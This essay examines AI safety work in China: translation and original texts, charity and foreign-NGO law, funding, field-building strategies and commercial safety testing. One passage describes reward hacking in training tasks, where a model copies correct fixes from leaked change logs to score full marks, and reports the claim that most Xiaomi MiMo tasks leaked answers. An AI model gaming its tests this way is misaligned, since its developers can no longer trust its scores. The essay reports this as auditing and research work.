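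Liu saw two possible futures. One was communism, in which AI makes everyone much better off. He stopped himself there, saying he was worried about the censors. The other was *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game set in a city that corporations control. In that future, a tiny minority would have the best AI and everyone else would have a feeble version. He kept working because he thought other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway.

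Many people in Western AI safety would recognise this account of a race that nobody can quit unless the others do too. But Liu concluded from it that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and said this was why he stayed at DeepSeek. He considered it especially dangerous for Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, to control such a system, and compared this to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. ChinaTalk called the comparison abhorrent. The proposal itself alarms many safety researchers, because nobody can recall an open model after release.

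The passages that ChinaTalk translated are mostly about power and work, and contain little about systems that escape human control. Liu took his picture of the future from a Polish game and his villains from San Francisco, but the passages are clearly not a restatement of Western ideas about AI safety.

Prominent Chinese outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered the post sympathetically. ChinaTalk reported that responses on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu were overwhelmingly supportive. Some people dismissed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's warnings about AI risk as tired alarmism, and others called his company "techno-fascist". Those who disagreed may have kept quiet, so the comments are a poor guide to opinion among Chinese researchers.

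Still, the reaction suggests a weakness in Todd's argument. He wanted EA to avoid giving China a bad first impression, but waiting could help only if nobody else gave one in the meantime. By 2026 some Chinese readers associated warnings about AI with an American executive who supported restrictions on chip exports to China, and that association may be as hard to undo as the impression left by a clumsy translation.

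### Chinese texts in English

Chinese writing is also translated into English. ChinAI has published several hundred issues, most of them based on a Chinese article or report. Concordia AI's newsletter summarises Chinese policy and research, and DigiChina translates official documents. The 2021 article on AGI, which includes some of Bostrom's ideas, also has an English version.

Translators choose what English readers see. Ding let ChinAI's readers vote on what he should translate next, and they overwhelmingly picked the CAICT report, which covers Chinese safety benchmarks. He had hoped for "The People who Resist AI", an article about Chinese people who dislike the technology.

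Even so, the Chinese report included several developments in AI governance outside China that Ding had missed, although he considered himself generally aware of such developments. Institutions like CAICT read foreign work very thoroughly, and a Chinese text that contains a great deal of foreign material may still add something of its own.

### A small sample

Testing Lao Mein's claim about proportions would require a count, and the table below is only a rough substitute. It sorts 11 Chinese-language texts, nearly all of which are described in English-language posts and newsletters about China in enough detail to classify them. The Harry Potter translation was added to these.

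| Text | Date | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Huang Tiejun's article on the superbrain | 2015 | Original |
| *Human Compatible* | 2020 | Direct translation |
| Article on AGI by Huang, Gao and others | 2021 | Mostly summary |
| Zhang Bo's speech on losing control of AI | 2022 | Original |
| *The Precipice* | By August 2022 | Direct translation |
| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | By January 2023 | Direct translation |
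| Sanlian Life Week interview | 2023 | Unclear |
| Huang's interview on spears and shields | 2025 | Original |
| CAICT's governance report | 2025 | Adaptation |
| Article on AI by Chen Yixin, minister of state security | September 2026 | Original |
| Liu Shengyu's post | September 2026 | Original |

Five of the 11 are original and three are direct translations, but these proportions mean very little. The sample is based on English sources, and nobody translates a Chinese edition of an American book back into English, so the sample contains too much original work. Counting by length would reverse the result, because the three translations are whole books and Liu's post is a blog entry.

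Three of the five original texts came from two senior scientists, one from a minister and one from an engineer, none of whom is known to have any tie to EA. The translations with a known link to the community were of books by EA-friendly Western writers. This pattern fits Lao Mein's description of the forums and explains why it was a poor description of China. The count would be fairer to EA's Chinese members if it included the anonymous project's articles, which are not available.

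Someone who reads Chinese could do a proper survey by choosing a month, searching WeChat and Zhihu for terms such as "AI alignment" and "loss of control", and having two people judge whether each of 200 randomly chosen articles is a translation or summary. If half were, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. The search terms would need to be specific, because *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", would on its own return thousands of articles about network security.

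### Dependence or a first stage

Some subjects began in China with translations. Around 1900 the scholar Yan Fu translated Thomas Huxley, Adam Smith and Herbert Spencer, and introduced many educated Chinese people to evolution, economics and sociology. He called economics *jixue* and sociology *qunxue*. *Jingjixue* and *shehuixue*, which came from Japan, soon replaced these names and are still standard. His names were therefore less permanent than one would expect from Todd's argument, and Chinese economists eventually stopped depending on translations.

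The Chinese name for effective altruism has begun to vary in the same way. The 2019 edition of Singer's book used 实效利他主义, which has a different word for "effective" from the one Todd criticised but keeps the word for altruism that he thought implied self-sacrifice.

The examples here suggest that many Chinese writers do more than repeat what they read, so their borrowing need not be a sign of dependence. ChinaTalk reports that political analysts in Beijing read the same blogs and posts on X as Americans do, but look in them for commercial motives or a coordinated plan against China. At a conference in Seoul in summer 2026, one of its writers spoke to a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years and read the research. The writer told him that Amodei sincerely wanted democracies to lead in a very powerful technology, and the man could hardly believe there was nothing more to it. He had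 access to everything Amodei had published, so another translation would not have helped him much.

Original texts only form a discussion if people answer one another. A reader of Logogram, the newsletter that published the essay on Chinese scientists, thought the ideas in it "narrow and shallow" for such senior people. That is a harsh judgement of three men's speeches, but the reader also had the good idea of creating a WeChat version of the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post technical arguments about AI safety and others criticise them in detail. On such a forum, somebody would probably have pointed out within a day that Huang's 2021 article contradicts itself about evolutionary algorithms.

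## Money, law and the argument over how to build a field

AI safety work in mainland China can lawfully draw on Chinese donations, foreign grants, state research funds and income from customers. The rules on who may receive each help explain why most of the work happens in universities and state-backed laboratories. They also bear on an argument, ongoing since Lao Mein's 2023 posts, about whether the field most needs teaching, high salaries, official backing or paying clients.

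### Chinese donations

Suppose five researchers in Beijing want to leave their jobs to study deception in language models full-time. They have found a rich Chinese donor and need an organisation that can take the money. Under Article 8 of the Charity Law, which ChinaFile has published in Chinese and English, a charity can be a foundation, a social group (a membership association) or a social service organisation. A private research institute could register as a social service organisation. All three forms must be non-profit, so an ordinary company doesn't qualify.

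The group's purpose should be acceptable. The law does not mention AI safety, but its charitable purposes include promoting science and other activities in the public interest, according to the bilingual 2016 text from ICNL, an American centre for non-profit law. It is probably harder to persuade the civil affairs officials who register charities that an unfamiliar group should exist.

Once registered, the five could take their donor's money straight away. They would need a separate permit to ask the general public for donations, and could apply for one after a year. They would also have to disclose their finances and accept government supervision.

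The donor can more easily give the money to a university's foundation for a particular professor's laboratory. This requires no registration, and the professor can start hiring students. The five researchers might not be hired, and if they were, they would work for the professor. A founder can also pay for the work himself, as CSAGI's did, for as long as his savings last.

China has plenty of registered charities that could make such a gift. Lu Zhiyuan, the minister of civil affairs, wrote in October 2025 that there were more than 16,000, with net assets of over ¥240 billion (about $34 billion).

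### When Party leadership entered the law

Sources differ on when the Charity Law began to require Communist Party leadership. In his October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino quotes the requirement, in Article 4, while describing the 2016 law. EconoTimes dates the requirement to a 2023 amendment.

The law texts show that EconoTimes is right. In the 2016 version, Article 4 requires charitable activities to be lawful, voluntary, honest and non-profit, and forbids them to endanger national security, but does not mention the Party. The amended version, in China Daily's *Charity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), opens the article with a new sentence that puts charity work "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". An official opinion on the draft, reprinted in the national legislature's yearbook, 全国人民代表大会年鉴 (2024), describes the amendment as writing the Party's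 leadership into the law. Legislators adopted it on 29 December 2023, with effect from 5 September 2024, according to Xinhua's *China amends charity law* (2023).

Corvino's main point still holds despite the correction, because the 2016 law already required charities to register and accept supervision. The five researchers would have needed official approval under either version. But the law became more explicit about political control after Lao Mein wrote his posts, while Chinese research on AI safety was growing quickly.

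### Two routes for foreign money

A foreign charity that wants to support the five researchers has to follow the Overseas NGO Law. The law took effect on 1 January 2017, according to its official English text, the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administration of Activities* (2016). The police, rather than the civil affairs ministry, administer the law.

The first route is to register an office in China. The foreign charity must be at least two years old and find an official Chinese body in its field that agrees to supervise it. It then registers with the police, submits a plan of activities every year, and pays for them through the office's bank account. Few AI safety charities would find this worthwhile, since many are small and some are too new to qualify.

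The second route is a temporary activity with a Chinese partner. The partner can be a government body, a public institution such as a university, or a registered non-profit, but not a company. The partner files the plan with the police at least 15 days beforehand, and the activity can last up to a year. According to EconoTimes, the money must pass through the partner's bank account, and the partner must record it separately. A London charity could pay for a summer course on alignment this way if a Beijing university agreed to host it and handle the paperwork, and the university could file again for the following summer.

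The London charity can't wire salaries to the five researchers, because a foreign non-profit that has used neither route is not allowed to pay people in China to carry out activities for it. It is also not allowed to fund profit-making activities there, so registering as a company would not solve the problem. A social enterprise that is legally a company may find it easier to sell advice to foreigners than to accept their grants.

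The law is less strict with universities. Under Article 53, other rules govern exchanges between foreign and Chinese schools, and between research institutions in natural science and engineering. A computer science laboratory at Oxford can therefore work with one at Tsinghua without using either route. An independent policy group can't count on the same exemption, though some of the questions it studies may be just as harmless.

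The law seems to have had a large effect on Chinese non-profits in general. Corvino cites Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, who found that many went from getting 80–90% of their funds from abroad to getting 80–90% at home. China had hardly any AI safety organisations to lose funding in 2017, and those that came later started under the new rules.

Foreign donors are still interested. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* reported that Coefficient Giving, the large funder close to EA, was looking for grantmakers with a China background in May 2026, and predicted that it would fund more work on AI between the United States and China. Coefficient Giving could fund a lot of this work without sending money to China, for example by funding Chinese-speaking analysts in Washington.

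### State grants and investors

State research grants mostly go to people who already have an academic post. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main public funder of basic research, pays these grants through universities and other approved institutions. A professor applies, the university holds the money, and the grant can pay for students and temporary staff. The foundation's standard grant for young scientists has been ¥300,000 over three years, or about $14,000 a year, which would support some students but not buy much computing power.

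A professor also has to fit safety into what the foundation wants to fund. The University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) describes a call that favoured the use of AI in scientific discovery, with projects on fusion energy and biomanufacturing. The paper describes the individual amounts as relatively modest. A researcher who wanted to study deception would have had to find money elsewhere in that round, though one call is weak evidence about state support for AI as a whole.

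A company can also raise money from investors. The state has committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures, as Leia Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, so a start-up that tests models might get some of it. Foreign money is scarcer. Deals with foreign investors fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, and since January 2025 American rules have restricted some investments in Chinese AI companies. Investors also expect a profit, which rules out most of the research the five have in mind.

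### Corvino's argument about money

Corvino argues that the main bottleneck for AI safety in China is material rather than ideological: "Independent Chinese AI safety has basically no money." He rejects the view that Chinese people are natural techno-optimists who regard talk of AI risk as paranoia. He also rejects the opposite view, that China has become convinced of the danger, which returns whenever Xi Jinping gives a speech on controlling AI.

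His figures for charitable giving in 2023 show how different the two countries are.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total donations | about $21 billion | $557 billion |
| Share from companies | 77% | 7% |
| Share from individuals | 22% | 67% |

Total charitable giving in America is about 27 times that in China, though the comparison is rough. About a quarter of American giving goes to churches and other religious bodies. The Chinese figure comes from a Tsinghua institute and a data company, which counted gifts of money and goods to non-profits and the Red Cross, according to EconoTimes. It may leave out gifts made directly to schools or hospitals.

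Corvino estimates that Western donors give AI safety between $250 million and $600 million a year, and expects the total to pass $1 billion in 2027 if Anthropic and OpenAI go public and make their staff rich.

Nobody has published a figure for how much money independent Chinese safety groups receive. Someone who knows the people involved described it as "basically no money". That is probably right, but it is a personal judgement and can't be compared with the Western estimate as if both had been measured.

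The size of Chinese philanthropy isn't enough to explain the shortage. Western spending on AI safety is 0.04% to 0.11% of all American giving. The same share of Chinese giving would be roughly $9 million to $23 million a year. At $100,000 a year per researcher, including computing and an office, that would pay for 90 to 230 people, compared with the handful of posts Corvino describes. Chinese donors also gave about $2 billion to scientific research in 2023, and 1% of that, or about $20 million, could fund the whole field.

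Corvino's account of who gives, and to what, is therefore more persuasive than his totals. Health and education together received 62% of Chinese donations, and 70% of the country's largest philanthropists gave to education. Companies provide most of the money, and a company that depends on official goodwill has good reasons to fund a school in a poor county before a few unknown researchers studying deceptive AI. AI safety in the West grew with money from a few wealthy individuals with unusual interests. Corvino cites a Forbes count of 539 billionaires in China and says that one or two of them could pay for a sizeable field.

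Some private Chinese money does go to open-ended research. In 2022 Tencent promised ¥10 billion over ten years for basic science through its New Cornerstone programme, which supports individual scientists for years at a time. These scientists are already established and hold university posts, so the programme fits Corvino's description. But it also shows that a Chinese company can lawfully fund work with no obvious product.

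### Can money and ideology be separated?

Corvino's distinction blurs once he explains the cause of the shortage. He largely blames laws that keep foreign money out and steer Chinese donors towards approved causes. The government made those laws because it did not want independent organisations setting their own agenda. He adds that it would be unlikely to let in much foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for reducing AI risk. The five researchers face a material obstacle, since they can't pay the rent, but it results from a political decision about civil society that donations would not change.

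He has a stronger case if "ideological" means hostility to the idea that AI is dangerous. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on American labs to slow down, the state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit". Western AI safety funders pay both for work to make models more reliable and for campaigns for a pause. If Schaefer is right, a Chinese group could find support for the reliability work but would have much more trouble raising money to campaign for a pause.

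Some people would also stay in their current jobs even if there were money for safety work. Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) discusses a post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who gives the race between companies as a reason for staying. A well-paid safety job might tempt him, but it would not end that race.

Counting the qualified applicants for each new safety job in China would be one way to test Corvino's claim. If hundreds of strong candidates applied for the ten posts ByteDance advertised, that would suggest people were waiting for salaries. If the company struggled to fill them, the shortage would be of something else, perhaps training.

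### Teach people first

Since about 2018, EA's Chinese field-builders have mostly assumed that people must understand the problem before they will work on it. On this view, few Chinese engineers have come across a careful argument about AI risk in Chinese, and those who do will find useful jobs on their own. Courses are cheap, and a student who never works on safety may still run a laboratory one day.

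Lao Mein thought teaching had been tried and failed. In his comments he compared alignment without paid researchers to role-playing, and said nobody builds a field in China by going around making speeches. A course can leave twenty graduates worried about AI but with no jobs in the field to apply for, and most will sensibly do something else.

Readers commenting on his second post, *AI Safety in China*, suggested ways around this. One proposed surveying Chinese people about which messages interested them. The same reader, who had heard in Albania of religious groups that taught English for free, later suggested offering courses in coding and AI that would openly include the risks.

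Something like the second idea has since had some success. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, say they have built one of the largest AI safety communities in China. They teach courses, often to employees of AI laboratories, and this has helped them get on good terms with several laboratories. They now want to place their own staff in these laboratories to find faults in how the companies train their models.

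The faults are in the practice tasks that developers use for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, gets an automatic score, and learns to do more of whatever scored well. If a model has to repair a program and the files include a log of earlier changes containing the correct repair, it can copy the answer and get full marks. Training then rewards it for finding shortcuts, and it may look for them in real work too. This is called reward hacking. According to CMLKevin and Sun, two-thirds of the practice tasks that Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked answers in such logs.

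Their plan suggests that Lao Mein underestimated teaching, at least when the students already work at the right companies, but it doesn't prove him wrong yet. They give no membership figure, and in November 2026 the auditing team was still a proposal for which they were seeking investments or donations. They would also need to choose between the two, because investors need a company to own and a foreign charity can't fund a profit-making one.

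### Pay researchers well

Lao Mein proposed hiring people instead. He guessed that ten expatriates doing field-building in Beijing would build less of a field than ten graduates doing technical alignment in Shanghai. Across both posts and the comments, he argued that talented Chinese graduates want to make money and work in a respected field. If they were paid generously to study alignment, he thought, they would tell their friends, and the subject would gain standing. Some of them would become experts whom the government listens to. He considered this influence on elite opinion more urgent than the research itself.

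The proposal was cheap by Western standards. He thought $50,000 to $100,000 a year was high pay for someone with a doctorate in the field, so ten such people would have cost at most $1 million a year in wages. That is less than half a per cent of the low end of Corvino's range for Western AI safety philanthropy.

Getting the money to Shanghai would have been harder. When a commenter asked how the Chinese government would respond to a well-funded project, Lao Mein answered that it would most likely do nothing, because it didn't care about the subject. But the Overseas NGO Law applies to foreign charities whatever they work on. An American foundation would have needed a Chinese partner willing to employ ten people on unusually high wages, and a university in that role might have refused to pay new graduates more than its own professors.

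Ten graduates would also have needed experienced supervisors, and China had few in interpretability, the subject Lao Mein suggested because outsiders can understand what it is for. Lao Mein also assumed that people join a field because it pays well. If so, they will leave when another field pays better, and the companies building the most capable models can outbid almost any charity.

No donor is known to have tried the plan. The closest thing to it is the alignment department that ByteDance set up in October 2026. A commenter had suggested in May 2023 persuading existing AI companies to create such departments, and Lao Mein replied enthusiastically that it could work. ByteDance's department avoids most of the problems above, since the company has the money, computing power and senior staff, and needs nobody's permission to pay them. But ByteDance can close the department whenever it likes,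 and the department's researchers are unlikely to recommend in public that the company stop training a model.

### Work through the state

The case for state institutions is that they already have money and authority. Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology have staff and budgets, and the working group on AI safety standards that Zhou Bowen chairs can shape the rules for every Chinese developer. If Beijing mostly listens to Chinese experts, as Lao Mein thought, a researcher inside one of these institutions may do more to influence policy with one good report than an independent group could in ten years.

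People and institutions with official standing have achieved results that no independent group could have managed alone. Since 2023, scientists with government backing have launched CnAISDA, and state bodies have expanded their tests to cover deception and loss of control. A young person who wanted a steady salary for AI safety research in China would probably start in a state-backed laboratory.

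Corvino calls this work very impactful, but objects that the state cannot replace organisations that develop ideas before officials think they matter. When he became interested in AI safety in 2019, much of what is now respectable sounded like science fiction. People in small American and British non-profits could work on it anyway, without having to convince anyone in government. A system built around the state is more hierarchical and gives more weight to credentials, so a 23-year-old with a strange idea will find it harder to get people to listen.

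Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from a major think tank with ties to the state. The report acknowledged that people could lose control of an artificial general intelligence, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered this unlikely in the near term. That ranking may be right, but if every safety researcher works for an institution that accepts it, few will be free to spend three years checking whether it is.

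The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. State institutions can evidently publish unwelcome results about Chinese products, though they seem to do so more readily when officials already recognise the danger.

### Sell safety testing

A business that sells safety testing needs neither a donor nor a government post, but it does need AI companies to have a reason to pay, which Chinese regulation gives them. A company must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* counts more than 6,000 filings so far. Each filing requires a safety report of over 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. The model must also pass a long test of sensitive questions without refusing too many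 ordinary ones.

A student start-up faces the same requirements as Alibaba, so vendors on the shopping site Taobao sell help with the paperwork. ChinaTalk's writer posed as a student founder and got quotes of ¥15,000 to ¥80,000 (about $2,000 to $11,000). One vendor promised to write the documents in 15 working days, expected the regulator to take about four months, and offered a full refund if the application failed.

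The refund is good for the customer but bad for safety, because a vendor who loses the fee when a product fails has no reason to look for faults that the regulator would miss. The regulator mostly looks for forbidden content. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan says that companies spend the overwhelming majority of their testing hours on political and social content. A vendor could profit from *anquan* testing without checking whether a model can help make a weapon.

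Larger firms offer more. RealAI, whose chief scientist is Zhang Bo, sells resistance testing and monitoring after release, and publishes research on AI safety, including loss of control. BotSmart combines help with filings with tests of "ideological alignment". Some developers buy more than the law requires. Zhipu AI, for example, has said it uses the internet company NetEase to test for dangerous capabilities before release. RealAI wouldn't tell ChinaTalk how many customers it had, so the size of this business is unknown.

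BotSmart claims that the Chinese AI safety market was worth over ¥89 billion in 2024 and could reach ¥242 billion by 2028. ChinaTalk doubts the forecast, and two calculations support that doubt. If all 6,000 filings had cost the highest price quoted on Taobao, the total would be ¥480 million, or about 0.5% of ¥89 billion, so BotSmart must be counting much more than help with filings. BotSmart also gives a growth rate of 22.3% a year, but at that rate the market would take five years to grow from ¥89 billion to ¥242 billion, not the four between 2024 and 2028.

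Demand for deeper tests depends mostly on what the government requires. Companies do rather little in public unless required to. A syndicated column in Jewish World Review cites a Concordia AI finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results alongside any release in the past year. But regulators could add cyberattacks to the existing tests without building a new system, and Sheehan thinks China is about as well prepared for this as a country can be. A Zhipu co-founder has predicted that China will have a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of 2026. AI agents may also increase demand for deeper tests. If a company were liable for whatever its agent did with a customer's bank account, a list of blocked words would offer little protection, and the company might pay for a serious attempt to make the agent misbehave.

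Even then, customers would pay for only some kinds of safety work. A developer will buy a test of its next product, but it has no reason to buy a theory of how to supervise machines far more capable than people, since its competitors could read the theory for free. Western philanthropists pay for much of that research, but in China professors would have to do it.

### One graduate's choices

A hypothetical student finishes a master's degree in machine learning in Beijing in 2027 and wants to work on AI safety. She speaks reasonable English and has no family money, and her parents expect her to get a proper job.

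She could do a doctorate with a professor who publishes on safety. In 2017 the finance and education ministries set the basic state stipend for doctoral students at universities under the central government at ¥15,000 a year, about $2,100. Universities and supervisors usually add to it, sometimes generously. Lao Mein guessed in 2023 that a competent graduate with skills Western companies look for could earn $30,000 or more in China, and vaguely remembered starting salaries above $100,000 for the best. Those figures are old and nobody checked them, but if the lower one is even roughly right, she would give up a lot of money for about four years.

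AI companies have few safety jobs, though more than in 2023. CMLKevin and Sun estimate that the main Chinese developers each have only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction. If there are ten such developers, that would be 50 to 100 posts, most of them filled. ByteDance's ten new posts are the obvious ones to apply for, but their pay is not public, and an applicant without a doctorate would be competing with people who already have one.

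An engineer might find it easier to join a testing firm such as RealAI. She would probably spend much of her time on content rules, and could learn how to attack models in the process. If she got into a state-backed laboratory, she would have more research and more security, but less say over what she studied. Concordia AI hires occasionally, but much of its work is policy advice and international meetings, which may not suit her.

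Starting her own group would be the hardest option. She could not simply apply to an American fund and receive the grant in her bank account, as a graduate in London can. She would need a Chinese donor or a university partner, and either would want to see a research record that she doesn't have yet.

Many graduates in her position will take an ordinary AI job and read about alignment in the evenings. That isn't necessarily a loss to the field. If she joins a company that trains large models and takes CMLKevin and Sun's course at weekends, she may be the one who notices that the answers are still in the log.
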